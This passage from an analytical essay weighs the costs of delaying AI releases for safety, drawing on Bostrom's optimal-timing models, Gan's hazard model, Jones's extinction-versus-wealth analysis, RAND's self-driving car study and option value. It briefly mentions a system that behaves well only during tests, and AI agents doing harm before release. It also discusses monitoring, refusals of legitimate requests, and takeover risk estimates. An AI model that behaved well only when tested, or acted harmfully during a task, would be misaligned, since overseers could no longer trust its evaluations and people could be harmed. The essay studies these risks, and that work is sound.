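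Total spending may still rise. Developers can use the savings to protect more of what they do, as OpenAI did when it extended monitoring from the runs it considered riskiest to a much wider range of training and testing. More capable models also need stronger protection, so last year's safeguard may no longer be good enough, even if it is now cheap. And companies have to keep paying for testing as long as they keep building new models.

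Some human oversight will probably remain expensive as long as people insist on making the final decision. AI can discard most false alarms, but a person responsible for stopping a dangerous run needs time to understand what is happening.

Refusing legitimate requests may be the hardest drawback of safeguards to eliminate. Better classifiers can distinguish a question about household chemicals from one about weapons, but a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask exactly the same question, and no classifier can tell them apart from that alone. The developer could ask for proof of identity, which would take the toxicologist some time and reduce their privacy, or it could answer both people or neither.

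## What users and society lose when AI is delayed

A refusal costs one user one answer, while a delay costs everyone whatever the system would have done in the meantime. If the whole stream of benefits moves back by the length of the delay, the loss is easy to work out:

Cost of delay = benefit per year × length of the delay in years

Suppose a system would be worth $10 billion a year. Releasing it three months late would cost $2.5 billion. If the system might also cause a $100 billion loss, the delay is worth its cost when it cuts the chance of that loss by at least 2.5 percentage points, for example from 5 percent to 2.5 percent. Cutting the chance only to 4 percent would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, less than half the cost of the delay.

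The yearly benefit should include only what the new system adds to existing systems. If an older model already provides $8 billion of the $10 billion, a three-month delay costs $500 million and has to cut the risk by only half a percentage point to break even.

The cost of delaying an AI system depends heavily on whether, and how quickly, users make up the lost time. Few systems reach their full value in the first year. Suppose a system's benefit grows steadily from zero to $10 billion a year over five years and then stays there. A three-month delay costs little at first, because hardly anyone would have been using the system yet. But if every later stage of adoption also comes three months late, the losses total $2.5 billion. If users catch up with the original schedule by the end of the fifth year, the delay costs $1.25 billion, and if they catch up within the first year, it costs $250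 million.

### The lives at stake

The best argument against delay comes from medicine. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) points out that 170,000 people die every day from disease, aging and other causes. He compares building superintelligence to a risky operation for a patient with severe heart disease, not to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient's risk of dying on any one day is small, but it adds up.

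About 62 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of those deaths, and a slowdown delayed that by a year, about 31 million people would die who could have lived. Amodei hopes AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he still wants an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability.

That is a terrible loss, but a global catastrophe could be far worse. If it killed all eight billion people, a one-year delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points. This calculation counts only lives, and only those of people alive today. Bostrom's paper also leaves out future generations, and someone who included them would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in risk.

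### Which deaths an earlier model could prevent

These figures assume that a slowdown delays all medical progress by a year. Delaying a single model may have much less effect. Anthropic initially delayed training its next model by six weeks. About 7 million people die in any six-week period, but an earlier model could have saved very few of them with new drugs. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory process. If a model discovers a drug six weeks sooner, it would save patients who would otherwise have died during some six-week period in the mid-2030s.

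A new drug can save only people who have the disease it treats. OpenAI notes that cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases account for 74 percent of deaths worldwide, or about 126,000 a day. If a new drug could prevent 1 percent of those deaths, a six-week delay would result in about 53,000 preventable deaths. That is less than 1 percent of the roughly 7 million people who die worldwide in six weeks, but more than enough to justify asking what the delay achieved.

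A faster search for drugs may not be enough to cure some diseases. Regina Barzilay, whose AI tools many drug companies use, says that medicine can't cure Alzheimer's or very advanced cancer because researchers don't fully understand these diseases at the molecular level, according to the Koch Institute's *AI at MIT*. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, the physician Emilia Javorsky challenges the use of a promised cancer cure to justify a dangerous race. Javorsky works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. More capable models might also help researchers understand the biology, so these arguments give more reason to doubt Amodei's timetable than to rule out the cures.

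The timetable is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's own figures for drug approval. For new drugs to reach patients within ten years, they would have to enter the regulatory process in the next two or three. He expects AI to "jam or overload" that process unless governments reform it. If drugs are already waiting for trials, one that joins the line six weeks later may not reach patients any later. Bostrom, too, doubts that AI systems somewhat short of human-level general intelligence would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need trials and then take time to spread around the world.

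A new model can save some lives without a new drug, for instance by catching a dangerous prescription, and hospitals could use it for this as soon as they trusted it. Existing models can catch many of the same errors, so the only lives lost to a delay are those that the new model would have saved and existing ones wouldn't.

Governments may be able to save more lives by shortening drug approval than by hurrying AI developers. Amodei expects that more effective drugs will need smaller trials, and he wants regulators to decide now what they would need before accepting AI predictions in place of some animal tests. Cutting one year from the approval process would save more than eight times as much time as discovering a drug six weeks sooner. But regulators in a hurry might approve more drugs that don't work.

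### Bad drugs and late drugs

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or by rejecting one that does. The first mistake is easier to see, because patients who die without a drug seldom know it would have saved them. By convention, a drug that does nothing should have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial.

In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should use the same approval threshold for every disease. They assigned a level of harm to each kind of mistake and looked for the trial with the lowest expected harm, assuming that a drug is as likely to work as not. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) describe the design in detail in an earlier version of the paper.

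They measured harm on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug with side effects does 0.07 of harm to each patient, which they estimated from data on the harm medical treatment does in the United States. Rejecting a good drug harms each patient as much as the disease does, based on the deaths and disability it causes. Delay also does harm, because every extra patient in a trial postpones an effective drug for everyone. In their calculations, adding 1,000 patients to each half of a trial does 4 percent as much harm as rejecting the drug.

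Montazerhodjat and Lo worked out the best trial for 25 of the leading causes of death, including these:

| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug | Patients in each half of the trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% | 2,028 |
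| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The usual 2.5 percent was too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases, though only slightly for several, and too lenient for the other five, which included diabetes and breast cancer. The 2019 version gives similar ranges, 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

The percentages are rough, because the calculation assumes side effects are equally harmful for every drug, and an unusually toxic drug would need a stricter test. *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026) still lists calibration to the conventional error rate as the first way to design these trials, which can combine new results with earlier evidence.

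The right amount of testing for an AI system depends on how much people suffer while they wait for it. It would make sense to accept weaker evidence for a system that helps treat pancreatic cancer than for one that writes advertisements, if both could do equal harm.

Frontier AI models, however, can harm people who never agreed to use them. A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, and a dying patient may gladly accept a test that lets more than a quarter of useless drugs through. Regulators can set a different standard for drugs for each disease, whereas an oncologist and a hacker may want the same AI model. They can also withdraw a drug from sale, but nobody can recall a model's weights once thieves have copied them.

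### Waiting for better self-driving cars

Self-driving cars raise the question of delay more directly, because a car can be safer than a human driver and still kill people. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model that Nidhi Kalra and David Groves built at RAND, an American research organization. It estimates American road deaths under different assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them, and how much everyone drives. Two of its 500 scenarios show how much waiting could cost:

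| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% safer than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The 20-year delay leads to 520,000 more deaths, or 26,000 for each year of delay. Most of these deaths come later, because the early self-driving cars start out only 10 percent safer than human drivers, who were killing about 37,000 people a year. The early cars improve as they gain experience on the road, and by 2035 they are about 90 percent safer than human drivers. People adopt the late cars faster, but this makes up only half of the delay, so the late cars reach 80 percent of miles driven in 2070, ten years after the early ones.

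In RAND's study of self-driving cars, waiting did not save lives in the long run in any of the 500 scenarios. Even so, Kalra didn't recommend selling the cars as soon as they were slightly better than people. She worried that a public backlash after a crash could halt the whole industry, and thought the best time was probably somewhere in between. Cruise's 2023 accident ended its driverless service but not Waymo's, so the backlash was narrower than she feared. Kalra's husband was running a self-driving vehicle company when the study came out, but RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced it.

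This is good evidence against demanding perfection from a system that is already better than what it replaces. If the pharmacy's checker misses fewer dangerous prescriptions than a pharmacist does, and improves with use, delaying its release to fix the last few errors will harm patients.

RAND's study of self-driving cars is much weaker evidence about frontier AI models. In RAND's model, the cars are safer than human drivers from the day they go on sale, while critics of a frontier model often doubt that it will do more good than harm. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says* reports that Kalra admitted no one yet knew how to demonstrate the required level of safety even for cars. RAND's model also leaves out terrorists who might hack the cars and use them as weapons. That may be a reasonable simplification for cars, but misuse is one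 of the main reasons for delaying a frontier model.

### Do slow users make delay cheap?

The formula can overstate the loss from delay if people wouldn't have used the new system right away. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that the pace of AI's effects depends more on how fast people and organizations change than on how fast AI's abilities grow. In safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind invention, according to *AI as Normal Technology*.

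A slowdown would also leave today's models in place. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, points out that people could keep using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini even if developers stopped building more powerful models tomorrow. Businesses could keep finding new uses for them, and the piece says the world is nowhere near making the most of them.

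Chris Selland, the entrepreneurship lecturer who favors industry-run oversight, told PYMNTS that it makes economic sense for developers to advance only as fast as the market can absorb their models. If he's right, developers would have slowed down anyway, and users and society would lose even less from a delay for safety. But developers showed little sign of slowing down in September, when Amodei wrote that progress had been drastically faster since about the summer.

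Slow adoption lowers the cost of a delay only if users can catch up. In the example of the system that takes five years to reach its full value, a three-month delay still costs $2.5 billion if every stage of adoption comes three months late. A hospital might catch up by spending those three months training its staff and reorganizing its records with the help of an older model. If it does nothing until the release, it will be three months behind for years.

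Some users also adopt new models almost immediately. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks between March and October, so its researchers would have lost a lot by going back to the spring's models. The few businesses that account for most of AI companies' business revenue may be in a similar position. If organizations hold back because current models are unreliable, a better model could speed up adoption and do more for each user.

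The slow-adoption argument is therefore fairly convincing when an ordinary business customer waits a few weeks, but much less so when the delay lasts several years or affects research in which each model helps to build the next. Kapoor and colleagues don't treat slow adoption as a reason to relax. They say that slowing change can buy valuable time, but that protecting existing institutions for their own sake holds back progress, as when people resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. In medicine, they want researchers to look for ways to speed up drug testing instead of just pointing out that it's slow.

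Withdrawing a model probably harms users more than releasing it late, because they may have built their work around it. In 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its two most capable models. According to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the company disabled both for every customer within hours. A developer that finds a serious problem before release can spare its customers such disruption.

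### Who loses most by waiting

Bostrom points out that the old and the seriously ill have the most to lose from a long delay. Someone with a 10 percent chance of dying each year is more than 100 times as likely as a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country to die while waiting another year for a cure. The 20-year-old can wait for a safer system with less risk, and has more years of ordinary life to lose if an unsafe one causes a disaster.

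Bostrom adds that people who are poor or miserable could reasonably accept more risk for the chance of a much better life. Although populations in poor countries are younger, he says that people there have fewer years left on average than people in rich countries. If governments give extra weight to the interests of the worst off, as many theories of justice recommend, he thinks they should want superintelligence sooner.

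That conclusion depends partly on what a long life is worth. Someone who believes people have had a full life by about 70 would give more weight to the young, and so favor a longer delay. Bostrom disagrees, because much of what makes old age unappealing is illness, which superintelligence might cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it didn't measure how large a risk they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

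If a short delay in AI holds up a new drug, the people who would lose most are those who will be gravely ill when it arrives, many of whom are healthy today. A patient with six months to live gains nothing from a drug that enters trials six weeks sooner, because the trials will take years.

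## How long to wait for a safer system

If safety work removes the same fraction of a system's remaining danger each month, each month of delay reduces the danger by less than the month before, while the losses from waiting continue. At some point, further waiting does more harm than good. Most attempts to find that point concern superintelligence, where lives could be lost by deploying either too early or too late, but the same reasoning applies to any system that gets safer with time.

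### Now or never

Bostrom, who compares building superintelligence to a risky operation, begins with a choice between launching it immediately and never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If the launch succeeds, medicine cures aging, and everyone faces only the risk of death that a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces now. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With x as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

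(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

The limit is so high because the potential gain is large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be about 67 percent.

These limits support haste much less than they seem to, because developers can also launch later. Someone who would accept a 97 percent risk rather than give up superintelligence forever should still wait a year if waiting would cut the risk to 50 percent.

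### A simple rule for waiting

Let P be the chance that a launch today would end in catastrophe, and suppose safety work shrinks P at a yearly rate s. Let m be the yearly rate at which people die of other causes. To get the long life, a person has to survive until the launch, and the launch has to succeed. Waiting a little longer affects the chance of both:

- Safety work raises the chance of a successful launch by s × P per year.
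- People die at the rate m, and each of them loses a 1 − P chance of the long life, which costs m × (1 − P) per year.

Waiting is worthwhile while s × P is greater than m × (1 − P), which means while P is above a threshold of m / (m + s). The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to that threshold, which takes ln(P₀ ÷ threshold) / s years from a starting risk of P₀. Damon Binder published a model of this kind in 2021, which compares the background danger of waiting with the one-time danger of the launch.

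An average of 40 remaining years corresponds to a death rate m of 2.5 percent a year. The best waits are then:

| Yearly rate at which risk shrinks | Launch when risk falls to | Wait if risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 56% | None | None | 24 years |
| 5% | 33% | None | 8 years | 20 years |
| 10% | 20% | None | 9 years | 15 years |
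| 20% | 11% | None | 8 years | 10 years |
| 50% | 5% | 1.5 years | 5 years | 6 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the optimal wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate pace. If progress is fast, researchers complete most of the safety work within a few years. If it is very slow, waiting improves safety too little to justify the deaths that occur in the meantime. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his fuller models.

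Nobody knows s, the rate at which the risk shrinks each year, and a wrong guess can be harmful. Suppose developers expect the risk to shrink by 10 percent a year and wait nine years, but it shrinks by only 2 percent a year. The risk falls from 50 to 42 percent, and in the model, a fifth of the people who were alive at the start have died by then.

The rule is based only on the chance of reaching the long life after the launch, so it leaves out the value of the years before it. Bostrom's formula includes those years by replacing the threshold with (m − m₁) / (m + s), where m₁ is the death rate after a successful launch. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and shrinks by 10 percent a year. If success would mean a 1,400-year life, the change lengthens the wait only from 9.2 to 9.5 years. But if success would raise remaining life only from 40 years to 60, the wait is about 20 years, because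 people then have much more to lose compared with what they could gain.

The answer also depends on the death rate, and Bostrom's is too high for short waits. About 62 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.8 percent. Bostrom gets 2.5 percent by spreading deaths from old age evenly over people's remaining lives. With m at 0.8 percent, the 9-year wait becomes 19 years. The best wait is somewhere between the two, because today's population would age in the meantime, but his simplification still makes an early launch look better than it should.

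### Impatience, better lives and fear of loss

Bostrom then adds three considerations. The table shows how each changes the best wait when the starting risk is 50 percent and shrinks by 10 percent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait |
| --- | --- |
| Life after success is longer but no better | 9.5 years |
| People value each year of life 3% less for every year they have to wait for it | 11.6 years |
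| Life after success is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| People are averse to risking the life they have | 8.5 years |

Discounting the future can make people more cautious, because the distant centuries they could gain count for little, while they would still lose nearly everything they value by dying early. It can also make them hurry if life after success would be twice as good, because each year of delay postpones the improvement and impatient people mind this more. In that case, the wait would be 9.3 years without discounting and 6.7 years with it.

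The better life after success would be, the shorter the best wait, but in this example it never drops below 3.4 years because people still want to improve their chances of living to see that life.

Bostrom accounts for risk aversion, noting that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them. He uses a health economics estimate that a life twice as long is about 1.67 times as valuable. A life 35 times as long is then about 14 times as valuable, which lowers the now-or-never limit only from 97 to 93 percent. But the estimate comes from research on ordinary lifespans, and people may care much less about their thousandth year than it implies.

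### Pausing once the system exists

This section has so far assumed that the risk falls at a constant rate. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once a superintelligent system is ready but not yet in general use. Researchers could then study the system itself instead of weaker ones, run it under tight restrictions, and use its abilities to help with the work. He imagines very rapid progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about a year, and then a slowdown as the easier problems are solved.

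Suppose the risk is 50 percent when the system is ready, and that it shrinks at a yearly rate of 200 percent for six months and 5 percent after that. Under the simple rule, developers should wait during the fast period until the risk is about 1 percent. But after six months the risk is still 18 percent, and the slower progress raises the threshold to 33 percent, so they should launch. Six months of work before the system existed, at 10 percent a year, would have cut the risk only from 50 to about 48 percent.

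Bostrom's advice is therefore "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is better to build the system sooner and pause once it exists. Hurrying is the more dangerous part of this advice, because if developers rush to build the system and competition then stops them from pausing, they lose both the safety research they could have done before building it and the research they planned to do during the pause.

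Developers can also use the pause to find out how dangerous the system is. In another of Bostrom's models, the initial risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Developers test the system each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. If they ran one test before doing any safety work, a pass would lower their estimate of the risk from 50 to about 20 percent, and a failure would raise it to about 80 percent.

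With tests like these, developers do better to decide in advance how they will respond to each result than to fix a launch date. They can launch quickly after repeated passes and hold back after failures. Bostrom points out that this works only if the people in charge let the results change their plans. Repeated passes could also mislead developers if, as Carlsmith fears, a system behaves well only during tests.

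Bostrom lists more than a dozen other ways a pause can do harm. Computers and algorithms might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden, dangerous leap when it ended. Work might move to less careful developers. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to stop later, though critics reply that this objection was stronger in 2023 than in 2026. A short pause might also never end, because the people in charge could find a reason to delay again on each new launch date.

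### Danger during the wait

In Bostrom's models, nearly all the danger from the new system comes at launch, but a system can also do harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) represents this danger with a hazard rate, the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The hazard has two sources. "State hazard" comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it adds up for as long as the model stays in use. "Step hazard" comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet, and it depends on how far developers advance, regardless of how long they take.

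Slowing down therefore leaves the total step hazard unchanged and adds to the state hazard, because the company spends more months with each dangerous model. Delay helps only if people use the time to make the models safer. In one of Gan's examples, a rule limits the computing power a company can use to improve its models, so the company finishes a year late. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

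Gan asks whether a regulator could guarantee both that the monthly risk of catastrophe stays under a ceiling and that no advance comes more than a year late. The deadline is there because a rival might overtake a company that waited longer. In the main scenario, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe on the way. The ceiling is about 4.9 percent a month, shared among three companies.

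Whether both promises are possible depends on how productive safety research is:

1. Without any safety research, the final model's state hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling. Researchers have to halve it almost six times.
2. With all of the company's computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months.
3. The deadline leaves 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 more.

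There is enough time if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, but if it is less than 57 percent as productive, no plan can fulfill both promises.

Gan also describes a plan that would work, in which the company spends a year on safety research alone and then develops its models on the original schedule, one year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can keep up the original pace with an eighth of that power instead of half and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises if research is at least 69 percent as productive as Gan assumes. At that minimum, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent instead of 75 percent.

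In exchange, customers get no service for 30 months. They lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years. That share is modest only because the later years are worth much more. Gan doesn't reduce the value of the full-speed services to account for the chance that a catastrophe ends them. At a 75 percent risk, customers would probably never have received most of the value they give up under the plan.

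If the regulator could be sure that safety research was as productive as assumed, the company could limit its period of exclusive safety research to 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. The chance of catastrophe would still be 8 percent. Better evidence about safety research could therefore allow the same promises to be kept with a much smaller loss to customers.

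Gan's plan also puts the pause much earlier than Bostrom's. In one comparison, a company pauses for a year and uses its research computing for safety work instead. Pausing at the beginning cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent, and no later start does better. Waiting helps if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learned early no longer applies. The best pause then begins after about nine months, but the risk is still 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. These results suggest that developers shouldn't leave all their caution until the end. They don't refute Bostrom, because Gan assumes that the danger ends when the final system is complete, which is when Bostrom's pause would begin.

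The numbers in the scenario are judgments, and most of them, including the 75 percent, come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan notes that another group of forecasters put the risk of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent, and that AI researchers' median estimates in surveys are between 5 and 10 percent. Starting from a lower risk wouldn't change the 57 and 69 percent limits, because Gan scales the ceiling to match. But all of the results depend on how much danger a month of safety research removes, which nobody has measured.

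### Trading extinction risk for wealth

If superintelligence makes people richer without making them live much longer, large risks are much harder to justify. The economist Jones (2023) asks in *The A.I. Dilemma* how long people should keep using AI if it made the economy grow by 10 percent a year but had a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone.

By his figures, a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk of losing that year is therefore as bad as losing about 6 percent of a year's consumption. That is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI at first. But as they get richer, extra goods matter less to them and life becomes more valuable in comparison. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

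How soon that happens depends on risk aversion, here a measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal. At a value of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At 2 or more, well-being has an upper limit that even infinite wealth can't exceed. Jones gets the following results:

| Risk aversion | Years of using the AI | Consumption afterwards | Total risk of extinction |
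| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, it costs 12 percent of a year's consumption, which is more than the gain. At that risk, nobody in the table should use the AI at all. The results depend heavily on the two values Jones uses for the risk, which he calls "completely made up".

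They also help explain why Bostrom can tolerate such large risks. The benefit he counts is mostly extra life, and Jones finds that gains of that kind can justify large risks even for cautious people, because longer lives and the danger of extinction are measured in the same units. If AI would halve death rates, Jones estimates that people with a risk aversion of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent. To justify a serious risk of extinction, an AI company would therefore need good evidence that its system will save lives, and faster growth wouldn't be enough.

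In *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?*, from SIEPR, a Stanford economic policy institute, Jones warns that AI entrepreneurs may accept risks that the average person wouldn't.

His model leaves out the option of pausing to make AI safer. Tom Houlden added it in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), along with economic growth from sources other than AI. This growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people would get richer even without AI. Corrected code that Houlden released later shows that pausing for safety work is sometimes the best choice.

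Society can also spend money to make the wait more productive. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million value that American agencies commonly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US output per person.

In his main case, AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of output every year for the decade, or 8.3 percent if the risk is half as large. Across a wide range of assumptions, the best level of spending averages more than 8 percent of output, although spending nothing is best when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it.

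Jones told Stanford's Graduate School of Business (Stanford GSB, 2026) that the right amount to spend on safety research is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Even 1 percent of American output would be over $310 billion a year. His estimate of how well the money would work is another guess, since nobody knows whether safety researchers could put so much money to good use so quickly.

If the money did speed up the research, the launch could be both safer and sooner. Under the simple rule, if the risk starts at 50 percent, doubling its rate of decline from 10 to 20 percent a year shortens the wait from about nine years to seven and a half. It also lowers the risk at launch from 20 to 11 percent.

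### Whose lives count

These calculations count only people alive today. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should instead set m to the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI, since humanity can outlast the deaths of individuals. If that risk is 0.1 percent and AI risk shrinks by 10 percent a year, the launch should wait until AI risk is about 1 percent. From a starting risk of 50 percent, this takes 39 years instead of nine, and roughly half the people alive today would die in the meantime.

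In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom himself made the best-known argument for putting the future first, which is that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. If humanity could flourish for a billion years, a thousand-year delay would use up only a millionth of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than one in a million.

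That argument depends on the future lasting that long. An online *Summary* of a paper challenging the "astronomical" value of preventing extinction finds that the value is overwhelming only if life improves quickly and people can also eliminate most later dangers. If humanity faced a 10 percent risk of extinction every century, it would survive for only about a thousand years on average, and the losses from a thousand-year delay would far outweigh the benefits.

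The 2026 paper reaches such different conclusions largely because Bostrom leaves out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom calls this restriction a "deniability clause" because Bostrom can say he is only working out what follows from one moral view, while policymakers may read the result as advice to hurry. Haggstrom has written about AI risk for years and counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking.

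Haggstrom also objects that the paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of being killed by AI in exchange for living to 1,000. And he notes that Bostrom never mentions consent. Haggstrom thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population before they launch superintelligence.

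In reply to critics, Bostrom has said that he doesn't endorse this moral view all things considered, but thinks it may be part of a better view and is worth examining separately. He adds that although governments talk about the future, they come closer to serving their present citizens than everyone who might ever live. People care about their children and grandchildren, but he points out in his paper that they also love their parents, who would gain from an earlier launch.

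This is a good defense of doing the calculation, but surgery is still a poor comparison because a patient agrees to the operation and risks only one life. Launching superintelligence would risk billions of lives, including those of many people who would have refused.

Other critics attack the calculation itself. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. Under his simple model, killing 97 percent of humanity so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would then count as an improvement, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. It would not count as one under his version with risk aversion.

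The models also treat death as the worst outcome. Some critics fear that a badly aligned superintelligence, or a well-aligned one under the control of a few powerful people, could condemn everyone else to lives worse than death. If such a life were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, and every failed launch led to it, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97 percent to 49 percent.

Critics also complain that Bostrom gives too little attention to other ways of living longer. If medicine cut death rates by 90 percent without superintelligence, the wait under the simple rule would grow from nine years to 30. Bostrom agrees that better medicine would justify waiting longer, and he models a sudden fall in death rates. But he notes that progress against aging has been slow, and his paper doesn't estimate how likely a breakthrough is.

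People can care about future generations without caring about everyone who might ever live as much as they care about themselves. One critic proposed assuming that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 50 percent that shrinks by 10 percent a year, Bostrom's basic model then gives a wait of about 20 years instead of nine and a half, which lowers the risk at launch from 19 percent to 7 percent.

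## Releasing a system gradually or to selected users

A developer can release a system to a few people, see what happens, and then decide whether to release it to everyone else. Bostrom instead treats a launch as a single event, after which everyone lives with the result. Whether a limited release works better than an ordinary launch or a longer wait depends mainly on whether anyone can undo the harm, and on whether people learn about a danger by waiting or by using the system.

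### What it's worth to keep a choice open

Suppose a company has built a system that will be useful for two years. There is an 80 percent chance that it is harmless and worth $100 million a year to users and society. There is a 20 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case releasing it does $500 million of harm that nobody can undo. The expected value of releasing it now is:

0.8 × $200 million − 0.2 × $500 million = $60 million

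This is positive, so the company seems to have good reason to go ahead. But suppose that a year from now it will know whether the system is dangerous. It can then release the system only if it is harmless, and the expected value of waiting is:

0.8 × $100 million = $80 million

Waiting gives up $80 million of expected benefits in the first year but avoids $100 million of expected harm, so the company should wait, even though an immediate release would do more good than harm on average. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open "option value". The company can still release the system next year if it waits, but it can't undo damage that a release has already caused.

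Releasing a system now can be better than waiting if the harm stops when the company withdraws it. Suppose a dangerous system does $250 million of harm in each year of use. Releasing the system now and withdrawing it after a year if it proves dangerous is worth 0.8 × $200 million − 0.2 × $250 million, or $110 million. Waiting is still worth $80 million.

This reasoning underlies the principle that Askell and colleagues borrow from Sunstein. He thinks regulators should pay extra to keep their options open when they face an irreversible harm and know little about how likely it is. The principle doesn't set the amount. In the first example, waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than $100 million in lost benefits. Delay can also do irreversible harm, as when patients die waiting for a drug.

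Whether a developer can reverse a release depends partly on how it distributes the system. When a model runs on the developer's own computers, the developer can switch it off, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It can't do that with an open-weight model, which people download and run themselves. Particle.news' *OpenAI Indefinitely Delays Open-Weight Model Launch* reports that OpenAI postponed such a model twice in four weeks in 2025 for extra safety tests, because it could never retract the weights. OpenAI released the model that August. Even switching off a hosted model can't undo harm that people have already used it to cause, such as data theft.

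### Learning by waiting and learning by using

The example assumes that the company will discover the danger just by waiting a year. Economists who study how fast society should adopt a risky technology disagree about whether that is realistic, so they give different advice.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a new technology that makes many industries more productive but might turn out to be disastrous. An industry that has adopted it may be unable to go back. In the model, people learn about the risk as time passes, and the longer they go without a disaster, the more confident they can be that the technology is safe, so industries should adopt it slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, industries should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly, because they have more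 to lose.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2025) shows that the best rate of adoption depends on how people learn about harms. If they can learn only by using AI in the real world, faster adoption reveals problems sooner, and regulators can then respond. The case for speed is stronger still if people can reverse their decision to adopt.

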